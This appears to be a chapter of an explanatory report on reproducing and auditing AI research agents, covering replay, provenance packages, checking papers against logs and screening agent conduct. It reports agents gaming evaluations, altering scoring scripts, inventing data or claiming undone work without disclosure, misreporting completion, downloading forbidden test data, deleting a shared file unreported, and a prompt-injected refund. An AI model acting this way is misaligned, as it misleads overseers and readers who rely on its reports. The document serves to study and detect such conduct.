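Estimates of how much determinism slows a model differ widely. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the lab's improved deterministic version. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch-invariant operations more than doubled response time and cut the text a server could produce by up to 74%. Its alternative, which pads each batch to a fixed size during generation, produced 15 to 324% more text than the batch-invariant approach.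 *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which total output fell by 56%, although only one request needed determinism. *EigenAI* (2026) puts the added response time at about 1.8%. The tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so it's hard to predict the slowdown at a particular laboratory.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A laboratory that runs its own open-weight model can decide whether repeatability is worth these drawbacks. Users of a commercial model are limited to the settings its supplier offers, which for some leading models may not include temperature.

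### How small differences compound

Suppose that each step of a 200-step run has a 99% chance of coming out the same as before, independently of the others. The whole run then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of repeating. For the dye campaign's 465 tool calls, the chance would be under 1%. To have a 90% chance of repeating all 200 steps, each step would need a chance of about 99.95%.

Real steps are not independent, because after one difference the agent works from a different context. The calculation still holds if 0.99 is the probability that a step repeats given that all earlier steps did. Its assumption that every step is equally likely to differ is less realistic. The first difference would then typically come around step 69, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often split within the first few percent of their tokens. In three of the four test conditions in *Same Patient,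 Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place clinical orders, the median first difference was at the very start of the sequence. Checking only the last steps of a run would therefore miss where variation usually begins.

Few scientists need every step to repeat exactly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, and this variation was not significantly related to success. That is reassuring for the average task, but less so for a statistical analysis. In the hospital study, specifications 2 and 4 called the same Python tool with different arguments, and only one gave a significant result.

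### Models, databases and samples that change

Suppliers can change a model or the way they route requests without telling users, so, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, running an agent again later is a new experiment. If the supplier retires the model, nobody outside the company can re-execute the original agent, although replay from the saved outputs still works.

How much this matters depends on what the model did. A review cited by the AIPOCH developers distinguishes models that produce something lasting, such as a script, from models that remain part of the calculation. The hospital's agent wrote Python code, which would still run after the model was gone. If the agent had instead read doctors' notes and classified the reason for each readmission, only the saved classifications would remain. The hospital could archive an open-weight model, but it would also have to keep the surrounding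 software, such as the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Alnasir notes that results may also depend on the hardware.

A silent change to a model service is harder to notice than a model's retirement. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how often a model chooses the recorded action when it faces the same context again. A laboratory could measure this rate on the day of the run and again later. A sharp fall in the rate would suggest that the service had changed.

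Websites and databases also change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay against a frozen environment. In a live rerun, a different result may come from the agent or from new data, and the researcher may be unable to tell which. To freeze the environment, the researcher needs the saved responses and a rule for handling new requests, because the agent may make requests in the replay that were not made in the original run. The researcher also has to undo any changes made in one attempt before starting the next.

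Liu and colleagues had already measured every well, so their simulator could answer any request from a fresh agent. Most laboratories measure only some of their samples and therefore cannot answer every request from existing data. If a measurement uses up or alters a sample, re-execution needs a new one and becomes a replication, in which a different result may come from the sample, the instrument or the agent.

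### The same verdict from different evidence

Two runs of an agent can reach the same answer from different evidence. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (November 2026), Yi, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that judged whether the literature supported biomedical claims. They compared runs by the documents the agent retrieved and read, the sentences it cited, and its verdict.

The study was mainly about faulty GPUs, which can produce wrong numbers without an error message. Yi and colleagues had saved search scores from such GPUs. They ran each case twice with correct scores and once with faulty ones, always with the agent itself on healthy hardware. The two correct runs reveal how much the agent varies when nothing is wrong. In the broadest set of cases, which did not require the fault to have changed the search results, 382 comparisons of a small Qwen model gave these results:

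| What differed | Between two correct runs | Between a correct and a faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 4 | 3 |
| Sentences cited | 8 | 5 |
| Verdict | 2 | 2 |

The faulty scores made no more difference than rerunning the agent. Someone who compared only the verdicts of the two correct runs would have missed at least six of the eight changes in citations.

Yi and colleagues also selected cases in which the fault had changed the top ten search results. In seven of these, the evidence changed in the same way in all eight batches of repeats, but the verdict did not change. In one, a small Gemma model judged a claim about how a protein becomes active in dying neurons. With correct scores it cited a sentence about autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their parts, and with faulty scores it cited one about sensing the size of microbes. Neither sentence supported the claim, yet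 both runs returned the correct verdict. A scientist who saw only the verdicts would have taken the second run as confirmation. The seven cases involve two claims and two small models, so they can't show how common this is.

In another experiment, an agent running on the much larger GPT-6.1 Sol decided which of 2,009 compounds to test for a heart-safety risk. Faulty predictions changed its decision in 39 of 102 requests. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of the 39, because the old values were still in the agent's context and in files it had made from them. Yi and colleagues then restored the messages, variables and files from before the agent read the predictions and supplied recomputed ones, which corrected all 39. A laboratory therefore needs snapshots of the whole working state to resume a run safely after an error, and a list of events may not provide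 them.

### Research packages

Another laboratory needs the files to repeat an agent's work. RO-Crate is a general standard for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of what they are and how they relate. An extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, describes the computation that produced them. The description helps a recipient find the right script, but does not guarantee that it will run.

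AIPOCH's .science package is a compressed archive designed for agent sessions. It contains the conversation, the workbench's own records, an RO-Crate description, the selected files and a list of contents. If the sender withholds a file, the package still identifies it and marks its contents as excluded. The software blocks some exclusions, for example when another part of the package contains the same data as evidence for a calculation. After import, the original history is read-only, and the recipient continues in a separate copy.

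The package leaves out the sender's passwords and any computation still in progress, and importing it does not run the code. It may lack details of the software environment, and it can't include a dependency that the workbench never recorded. In both sessions the developers examined, the table linking results to their input files was empty, so a reader had to work out the inputs from the code. A package from the hospital study might have to leave out discharges.csv, and the outside statistician could then inspect specification 4 but not rerun it.

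The developers also compared the format with an ordinary, well-documented folder from the same session. Both the folder and the package contained evidence for all seven test questions, such as which version of a file a reviewer had checked. The format's advantage seems to be that it keeps these links intact when a session moves. So far, the developers have tested this only between projects in a single installation of their software.

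### The state an agent faced when it acted

Replay is useful to a safety auditor because it recovers the agent's state when it acted. Shah defines this state as the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the full message history at that step. The auditor seldom needs the agent to generate the same text again.

For the hospital's export at 10:46, the auditor could check whether the context contained the export rule and the data manager's approval. An agent that ignored a rule in its context needs a different fix from one that no longer had the rule. The log has to store the context as the harness sent it. If the harness had replaced early messages with a summary that omitted the rule, an auditor reading the full transcript would wrongly assume that the agent still had it.

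The auditor can also test whether the decision was typical. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out an earlier decision. To find that decision, Shah's method keeps everything before a given step fixed, has the model choose that step again, and continues the run many times to see how often the bad outcome returns. Choosing an early step again also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant step can appear to matter. The method therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still significantly changes the outcome.

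Shah checked the method on small artificial cases with a known cause, and it found the right step. The method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so an auditor would have to replace the hospital's export tool with a simulated one. The test also needs the original model. If the supplier has retired it, the auditor can still find out what the agent knew when it exported the file, but not how often it would have done the same.

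## Checking a paper's claims against the log

A reviewer can often check whether a paper describes a run correctly without repeating the run, by comparing each statement in the paper with the recorded events and files. In the hospital study, this would reveal the four unreported specifications.

### Selection among attempts

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test for an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of finding one. For n independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20. An agent can run 20 tests in a few minutes. If the paper reports only the one that reached significance, it looks the same as a paper based on a single test, but a complete log also contains the other 19.

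A reader can also use the number of attempts to correct the p-value. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With five attempts, the hospital's p = 0.03 becomes 0.15. This is somewhat too strict, because one attempt gave no result and the others shared many of the same patients, but leaving the p-value at 0.03 is too lenient.

Agents that write whole papers can make this kind of selection automatically. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished manuscript. They invented a puzzle so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might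 require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent has to develop a program that learns to predict the label.

Researchers normally split the data for such a project into three parts. They train the program on the training data, compare versions of the program on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end, to get the score they report in the paper. Choosing a version by its test score is much the same mistake as choosing a specification by its p-value.

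To check whether the systems were wrongly using test scores to choose experiments, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data. They had each system's own scoring step pick the best candidate, then reversed only the test scores and had it pick again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

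| Candidate chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

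The test scores clearly influenced both systems, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate's test score looked good. A reader of the resulting paper would see only a high test score.

The evidence on the other three failure modes was more mixed. One was choosing easy benchmarks (the datasets researchers use to compare methods). Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty tiers when the prompt included earlier best scores, and 18% when it did not.

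Luo and colleagues also tested for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. They deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. They found no training on the test data. However, four of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100% after the system used a smaller sample or made up its own data. The papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also substituted invented data in one run. Its log shows that it did so to speed up the work, but its paper did not mention the change.

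The last was reporting only whichever of two equally valid measures gave better results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first, not on which gave better results. Much of this looks like carelessness rather than deception, but readers need to know about it either way.

### Detection with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then measured how many of these flaws an automated auditor could find. For each failure mode, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. When the systems had produced too few flawed examples, the researchers planted the flaw in the code and edited the log to match. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

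| Failure mode | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the paper alone gave this auditor almost no help. The F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. An auditor that flagged every project would score 0.67, so the result is less impressive than it looks, and accuracy is the fairer measure here.

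The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the table does not separate their effects. The code alone might reveal leakage, since it contains the faulty data split. To detect selection, the auditor needs the history of the other attempts, and the final script is little help. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and a current one would probably do better with the same material.

### Papers that do not match the work

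*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined complete papers on real scientific problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming work in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and specified what each follow-up had to establish to succeed. Nine agents that ranked among the best in August 2026 attempted all 15, with no time limit. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded the 135 submissions on integrity, completeness and whether they met the scientist's standard.

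None of the submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common problems, which often occurred together, were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had never done (68). Only two submissions presented results typed into the code as if the agent had computed them. The 21 that passed on integrity came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

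A submission failed if it missed a single integrity item. Even when Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the items, only 31 of the 135 submissions passed, all from the same three agents.

An agent's completion check can miss runs that the agent planned but never launched. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. An auditor can find the gap by comparing the runs with the original plan, which appears earlier in the log.

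Files or records required by the instructions were often missing or insufficient, affecting 128 submissions. They included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and separate training logs for each random seed. Without the plan, nobody can tell which comparisons the agent chose in advance.

The count of 114 depends on how reliable the judge is. It graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. Scientists who read some of the papers agreed with it on all 41 points about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. But they did not check the papers against the logs, so their agreement is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are correct.

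### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the files that Lee and colleagues had released to check whether the agents had made up their results. Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, with one doing most of the labelling. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled in the final sample.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 could be traced to the result the paper described. For 47, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining 6 had no supporting source in the files, but the agent might not have invented them, since it could have calculated a number without saving it or quoted one from another paper. The team deliberately oversampled some kinds of numbers and, after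 adjusting for this, estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

Some papers take a real number from the files and attribute it to the wrong thing. One paper said a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for the new method, but that score belonged to the baseline, the older method that the new one was supposed to beat. Such a mistake can change a paper's conclusion, even though the agent did run the experiment that produced the number.

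Searching the files for the reported number usually misses these errors, because the number is often there. In the labelled samples, a simple search found a match for 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers and for 88% of decoys, which the researchers made by slightly changing reported numbers. An agent's files may contain thousands of values, so one of them will often match a number of only a few digits by chance.

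Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also looks at the words around the number. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts each number with a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the table's labels.
2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
3. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels and file path of each match.
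4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. The checker certifies the number only if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words attached to the value in the file, the score in step 3 is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Suppose the paper's sentence has 10 relevant words, the file entry has 5, and they share 3. Together they contain 12 different words, so the score is 3/√(10 × 12), or about 0.27. In one real case, a paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and certified the reported value. In another, a reported error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not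 certify the value.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. On submissions set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable. But it would certify only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample), so a reviewer who treated "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right.

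Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. When the two methods agreed that a number was traceable, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A sensible procedure would be to use the checker first, have a language model sort the numbers it can't certify, and have a person review any that remain doubtful.

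The team ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge examined only two or three items about numbers per submission, so it may have checked headline results that were correct and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because some of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers were traceable but appeared in sentences too crowded for the checker.

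A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's own harness, regraded 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both ranked the OpenAI agents' submissions first, so the official judge's ranking does not seem to be simple favouritism towards its own company's models. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. Nobody has settled which judge was right in the disputed cases, so the finding that most submissions failed is more reliable than the exact figure of 114.

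Human researchers also report wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, in which about half the papers had at least one p-value that did not match the reported statistics. An agent, however, leaves behind the files needed to find the cause. Developers could also prevent many of these errors by having the agent insert numbers from labelled result files instead of retyping them.

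A number from the right source can still be misleading if it is the best of several, like the hospital's 0.86. In *InnovationEval*, a study by the research group Epoch AI summarised by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents ran many near-identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the effect of the improper selection.

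### Claims in literature reviews

A literature agent's claims need a different check, since the evidence is usually a passage of text rather than a value in a results file. The checker first has to separate the claims, because one sentence may contain two claims with a single citation. It then has to find the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it, or is only about the same subject. It should also look for conflicting evidence in the papers the agent found but did not cite.

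Suppose a second agent, with internet access, writes the introduction to the hospital's paper. The introduction states that earlier trials found fewer readmissions after phone calls, and cites one of those trials. The log records the search query, the results and when the agent opened the trial report. These entries would be the same if the trial had found no difference in readmissions, or had measured only patient satisfaction. The log shows that the agent had access to the report, but somebody still has to read the relevant passage to check that it supports the claim.

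A search log can be more useful for finding bad citations than for confirming good ones. If the agent opened only a trial's abstract, it had a weak basis for a detailed claim about the trial's methods. If no search returned the cited paper, the model may have recalled it from training or made it up. The log is more useful if it also contains the text the agent received, since web pages change.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain why mismatches are common. Many search tools turn texts into lists of numbers and retrieve those whose numbers are most similar to the query's. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will favour papers that mention both X and Y, including papers that found no benefit. They cite another group's tests, DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80% across systems. They also describe how the chemistry agent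 ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that used different catalysts or starting materials. A chemist could have carried out the synthesis without noticing that the citations were wrong.

A standard provenance graph may show that a paragraph came from a particular paper, but PROV's core relations do not include "supports" or "contradicts". Rasheed and colleagues want agents to record these relations for each important claim as they write it, so that readers can search for unsupported or disputed claims. They propose four measures of how well an agent does this: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Audit effort is particularly relevant to reviewers, because checking a claim against a 40-page article may take an hour even when the link is correct.

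A weakness of the proposal is that if the same model writes the claim and labels the evidence, it may repeat its own misreading in the label. A checker can use the label to find the relevant passage, but still has to confirm that the passage supports the claim. A correct verdict does not replace this check either. In the study by Yi and colleagues, an agent reached a correct verdict while citing sentences that did not support the claim.

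### Auditors that read and rerun the record

Some paper-writing systems include an agent that reviews the draft. Rasheed and colleagues point out that this agent often relies on the same evidence as the writer, so it may check only whether the paper is self-consistent. They describe a project by The AI Scientist meant to reduce the cost of training a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved but the cost rose, and the paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". A reviewer has to compare the conclusion with the original task to notice this.

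*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that keeps the audit agent separate from the agents that do the research. The system saves each request, the resulting report and any code changes as a checkpoint, so the audit agent can examine a specific piece of work without reading the entire history. A scientist can ask the audit agent where a claim came from, have it rerun the analysis, or return the project to an earlier checkpoint.

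The researchers tested whether organising the record this way made errors easier to find. DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent had each worked on classifying stars that vary in brightness. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's results and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with those of the other two systems. When it had only the reports, its scores ranged from 0.135 to 0.315.

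The errors that auditors missed suggest how to organise a log. Even a complete log may be of little help if nothing connects the relevant entries. A report based on Kosmos's work inflated the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file instead of giving the correct figure. In the coding agent's case, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the log, but scattered over several experiments.

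Altered claims are easier to find than many real errors because the log contains the correct version. The test measures whether an auditor can match a report to its record, but not whether the auditor would recognise a bad method that the agent followed and reported accurately.

A small study with human reviewers gave similar results. Eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four received the paper and code, and the other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent. The second group averaged 3.5 planted errors per person, compared with 0.25 in the first. Only 14 of the 33 problems the second group reported matched a planted error, and the rest could have been real errors or false alarms. The study cannot separate the effect of the log from that of the audit agent, and four people per group is very few. But reading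 the code unaided for an hour was evidently a poor way to find this kind of error.

The audit agents also found problems that nobody had planted. One traced some predictions in the protein project to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded despite an instruction not to. The log showed in which round this happened, so the researchers blocked the relevant web addresses and restarted from the checkpoint saved at the end of round 5. The log entry was useful for checking both the science and the agent's safety, because the download could have inflated the test score and also broke the agent's instructions.

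In another case, DiscoveryAgent was looking for paralogs, genes that arose by duplication from a common ancestor, and grouped genes by the first letters of their names. This put all genes beginning with "CD" into one family, although many are unrelated. The code ran correctly and the paper could have described it accurately, so an auditor had to rely more on knowledge of biology to see that the method made no sense.

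### Logs in peer review

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code for any research that an AI system carried out autonomously. The results from the paper alone strongly support requiring more than a manuscript. By 2025, papers by AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, had already passed peer review at workshops of one major AI conference and at the main meeting of another.

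Checking would take considerable work. Suppose one submission in ten has a particular flaw, and a journal uses an auditor as accurate as the one in Luo and colleagues' test. Out of 1,000 submissions, the auditor would flag 78 of the 100 flawed papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Editors would have to investigate all 348 to find the 78, and repeat this for every other type of flaw. Newer auditors should produce fewer false alarms, but journals would receive logs in many formats, some as disorganised as those that caused trouble in the DiscoveryAgent study.

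Selective logging is harder to deal with. A researcher could run an agent 20 times and submit only the log of the one run that found something. That log might be complete and accurate, yet if there were no real effect, the chance of a false finding across the 20 runs would again be 64%. A researcher could also explore the data in a separate program and start the logged agent only after deciding what to test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that leaves no sign in the log. A journal would have to ask researchers about all their work on a question, and it could not easily verify the answer.

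Journals currently ask for much less. As of December 2026, they ask for disclosures of AI use, which Trattner considers insufficient. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reviewers mainly evaluated the final paper and only sometimes the code. Individual journals or conferences may ask for more. The ethical duty to monitor and audit agents is also unsettled, and Pennock leaves it as a subject for future research.

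Journals could begin by asking for the final code, labelled result files, and a harness-generated list of every run and attempt, rather than the complete log. Reviewers could use the result files for the kind of checking that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested, and a statistician could use the list to correct for selection. Authors could also submit a short decision record and provide the full log on request. This would spare reviewers most of the reading. An author could still leave runs off the list unless it came from a system that the author could not edit.

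## Checking an agent's conduct against the log

An agent can break a rule during a run that the paper describes accurately. If the hospital's agent had opened a second table containing patients' names and never used it, the odds ratio and the code for specification 4 would still be correct, but a safety auditor would care that the agent had opened the table.

In research runs, an auditor mainly looks for five kinds of conduct:

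| Conduct | Example | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside the task | The hospital's agent opens a table of names | File and network events with the permissions in force at the time |
| Changed safety limits | An agent raises a microscope's voltage limit | The old and new values, who made the change, and any approval |
| Tampering with scoring | An agent edits the script that calculates its score | Hashes of the script before and after the run, and each use of the test data |
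| Hazardous requests | An agent asks a tool how to make a toxic compound | Prompts, tool arguments and refusals with the approved task |
| Unapproved spending or orders | An agent buys reagents beyond its budget | Orders and invoices with approvals |

An auditor cannot always judge an agent's conduct from its permissions alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It may well have had permission to delete files there, so an auditor would need to know who was using the file to recognise the problem.

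### The steps of an audit

The auditor should first check that no runs are missing. At the hospital, the auditor could compare the harness's list of runs with the model supplier's bill and the computing cluster's job records. A job that matches no run on the list may be an unlogged run. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

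Software then applies fixed rules to every event. One rule might flag any file opened outside the approved folder, and another might flag any export unless a file with the same hash had already been approved. Such rules take little compute, give the same result each time and show which event broke them. If a missing field makes it impossible to tell whether a rule was broken, the auditor should list the case separately and not count it as a pass. The main weakness of fixed rules is that they catch only the problems somebody anticipated.

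Even a low error rate per tool call adds up over a long run. Nian and colleagues report a 1.2% false-flag rate for the Aegis gate. At that rate, a harmless run with as many calls as the dye campaign (465) would produce five or six false flags on average. If the errors were independent, more than 99% of such runs would contain at least one false flag.

A language model can look for conduct that is hard to define in a rule. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for its auditing agent. The agent first uses the original paper, the code and the task to work out what a fair evaluation would be. It then reads the whole log in order, including attempts that the research agent later reversed, and checks suspicious entries against the code. For each finding, it gives the position in the log, the action, a quotation from the reasoning text, the evidence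 in the code and a severity rating. A person can then check the finding without reading the whole log.

The auditing model should preferably come from a different company than the research agent's model. *CrossAudit* (2026) points out that language models tend to favour their own output, partly because they recognise it, and that models trained on similar data may share blind spots. The auditor's quality matters more when the log is badly organised. In the DiscoveryAgent study, Queen and colleagues found that auditors running on Terra and Luna lost more accuracy on the other systems' records.

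Finally, a person reviews the flagged events. For each one, the reviewer needs the context the harness sent to the model, the permissions in force and the events that followed. The reviewer may conclude that the agent complied, that it broke a rule, or that the log is insufficient to decide. Reviewers make mistakes too. The two human annotators in the X-ray study agreed only moderately about the purpose of messages, so a second reviewer is worthwhile in serious cases. The hospital could also mix a few known violations into the queue to help estimate how often its reviewers miss them.

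### Docent and Inspect Scout

Auditors can use existing software for much of the reading. Docent, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, lets a user search agent transcripts with a plain-language question, such as "Where did the agent try again after a refusal?" A language model reads the transcripts and finds matching passages, and Docent can group similar results. This kind of search is most useful at the start of an audit, when the auditor does not yet know what kinds of misconduct to expect and may rephrase the question several times.

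Inspect Scout is better suited to checks that an organisation repeats. It is an open-source companion to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Users write scanners, small programs that examine each transcript by matching patterns in the text or by asking a language model about it. Scout can run scanners over thousands of transcripts and compare their answers with labels assigned by people. Auditors need this comparison to know how reliable a scanner's flags are.

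Neither tool can find an action that is missing from the transcript, so the hospital would still need operating-system records to check file access.

### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a screen catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million runs would include 100 bad ones, and the screen would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, or about 111 false alarms for each bad run caught. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, checking all of them would take nearly 1,700 hours.

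In general, if p is the share of runs that are bad, s the share of bad runs that the screen catches and f the share of harmless runs that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of runs that are bad | True alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
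| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.1 |
| 5 in 12 | 375,000 | 5,833 | 0.02 |

The last row uses the share of tasks on which agents gamed their evaluation in a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues. A screen that works very well for inflated scores could therefore be almost useless for a rare biological hazard. The rate of cheating also depends on the agent. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's cheating tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those scenarios exist to test for cheating, so the rates in ordinary research are probably lower.

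When misconduct is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few bad runs. In the first example, a screen that caught all 100 bad runs would still produce 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would reduce that to 11 false alarms for each true one. A second screen with the original error rates, applied only to the flagged runs, would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. This assumes the two screens make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use similar models.

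Auditors can also concentrate on runs where misconduct is more likely or would do more harm, such as those that can place orders or control instruments. Random checks can still find common problems that the screen misses, but they are unlikely to find rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 runs is bad, an auditor would have to sample about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including even one bad run.

### Agents that scored their own work

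Scientific and safety failures coincide when an agent tampers with its own score, because the result is wrong and the agent has interfered with the means of checking it. Zhong and colleagues encountered this when they asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for science. In the pilot, the agents received the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks and reported their own results. On 5 of the tasks, the researchers found severe evaluation gaming, which took four forms:

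- reporting results from only a favourable part of the test data
- using the test data to choose a model or its settings
- changing the scoring script or replacing the official measure
- writing final answers directly into the code, copying earlier predictions, or claiming to have accidentally deleted a legitimate model

Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the agents meant to cheat. Research code often lacks fixed data splits or a clear definition of the score, so an agent that tries every way to raise its score may end up using an improper method.

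The main study used 25 cleaned-up tasks from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields and separated the work into three stages. The research agent had access only to the training and validation data. A second agent ran the submitted model on the test data in a software environment that shared no files with the research agent's. A third agent, normally Claude Opus 4.6, audited the complete run. The study tested four research agents, running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with up to 12 hours for each run. Their average improvements over the published models ranged from 4.4 to 10.4%, and the auditor flagged none of their runs.

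Two of the four research agents used models from the same family as the auditor. To check for favouritism, the researchers had models from all three companies audit 40 runs, half the total, and again they flagged none. The three auditors also each flagged the gaming in all five pilot runs known to contain it. People agreed with all 15 of those reports and with another 15 on clean runs.

This is good evidence that auditors can catch blatant gaming, but five known cases are too few to show how often they miss it. An auditor that missed 40% of such runs would still have about an 8% chance of catching all five. The gaming in these runs may also have been easier to spot than average, because the researchers had already identified it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out subtler behaviour, such as a self-serving interpretation of the task.

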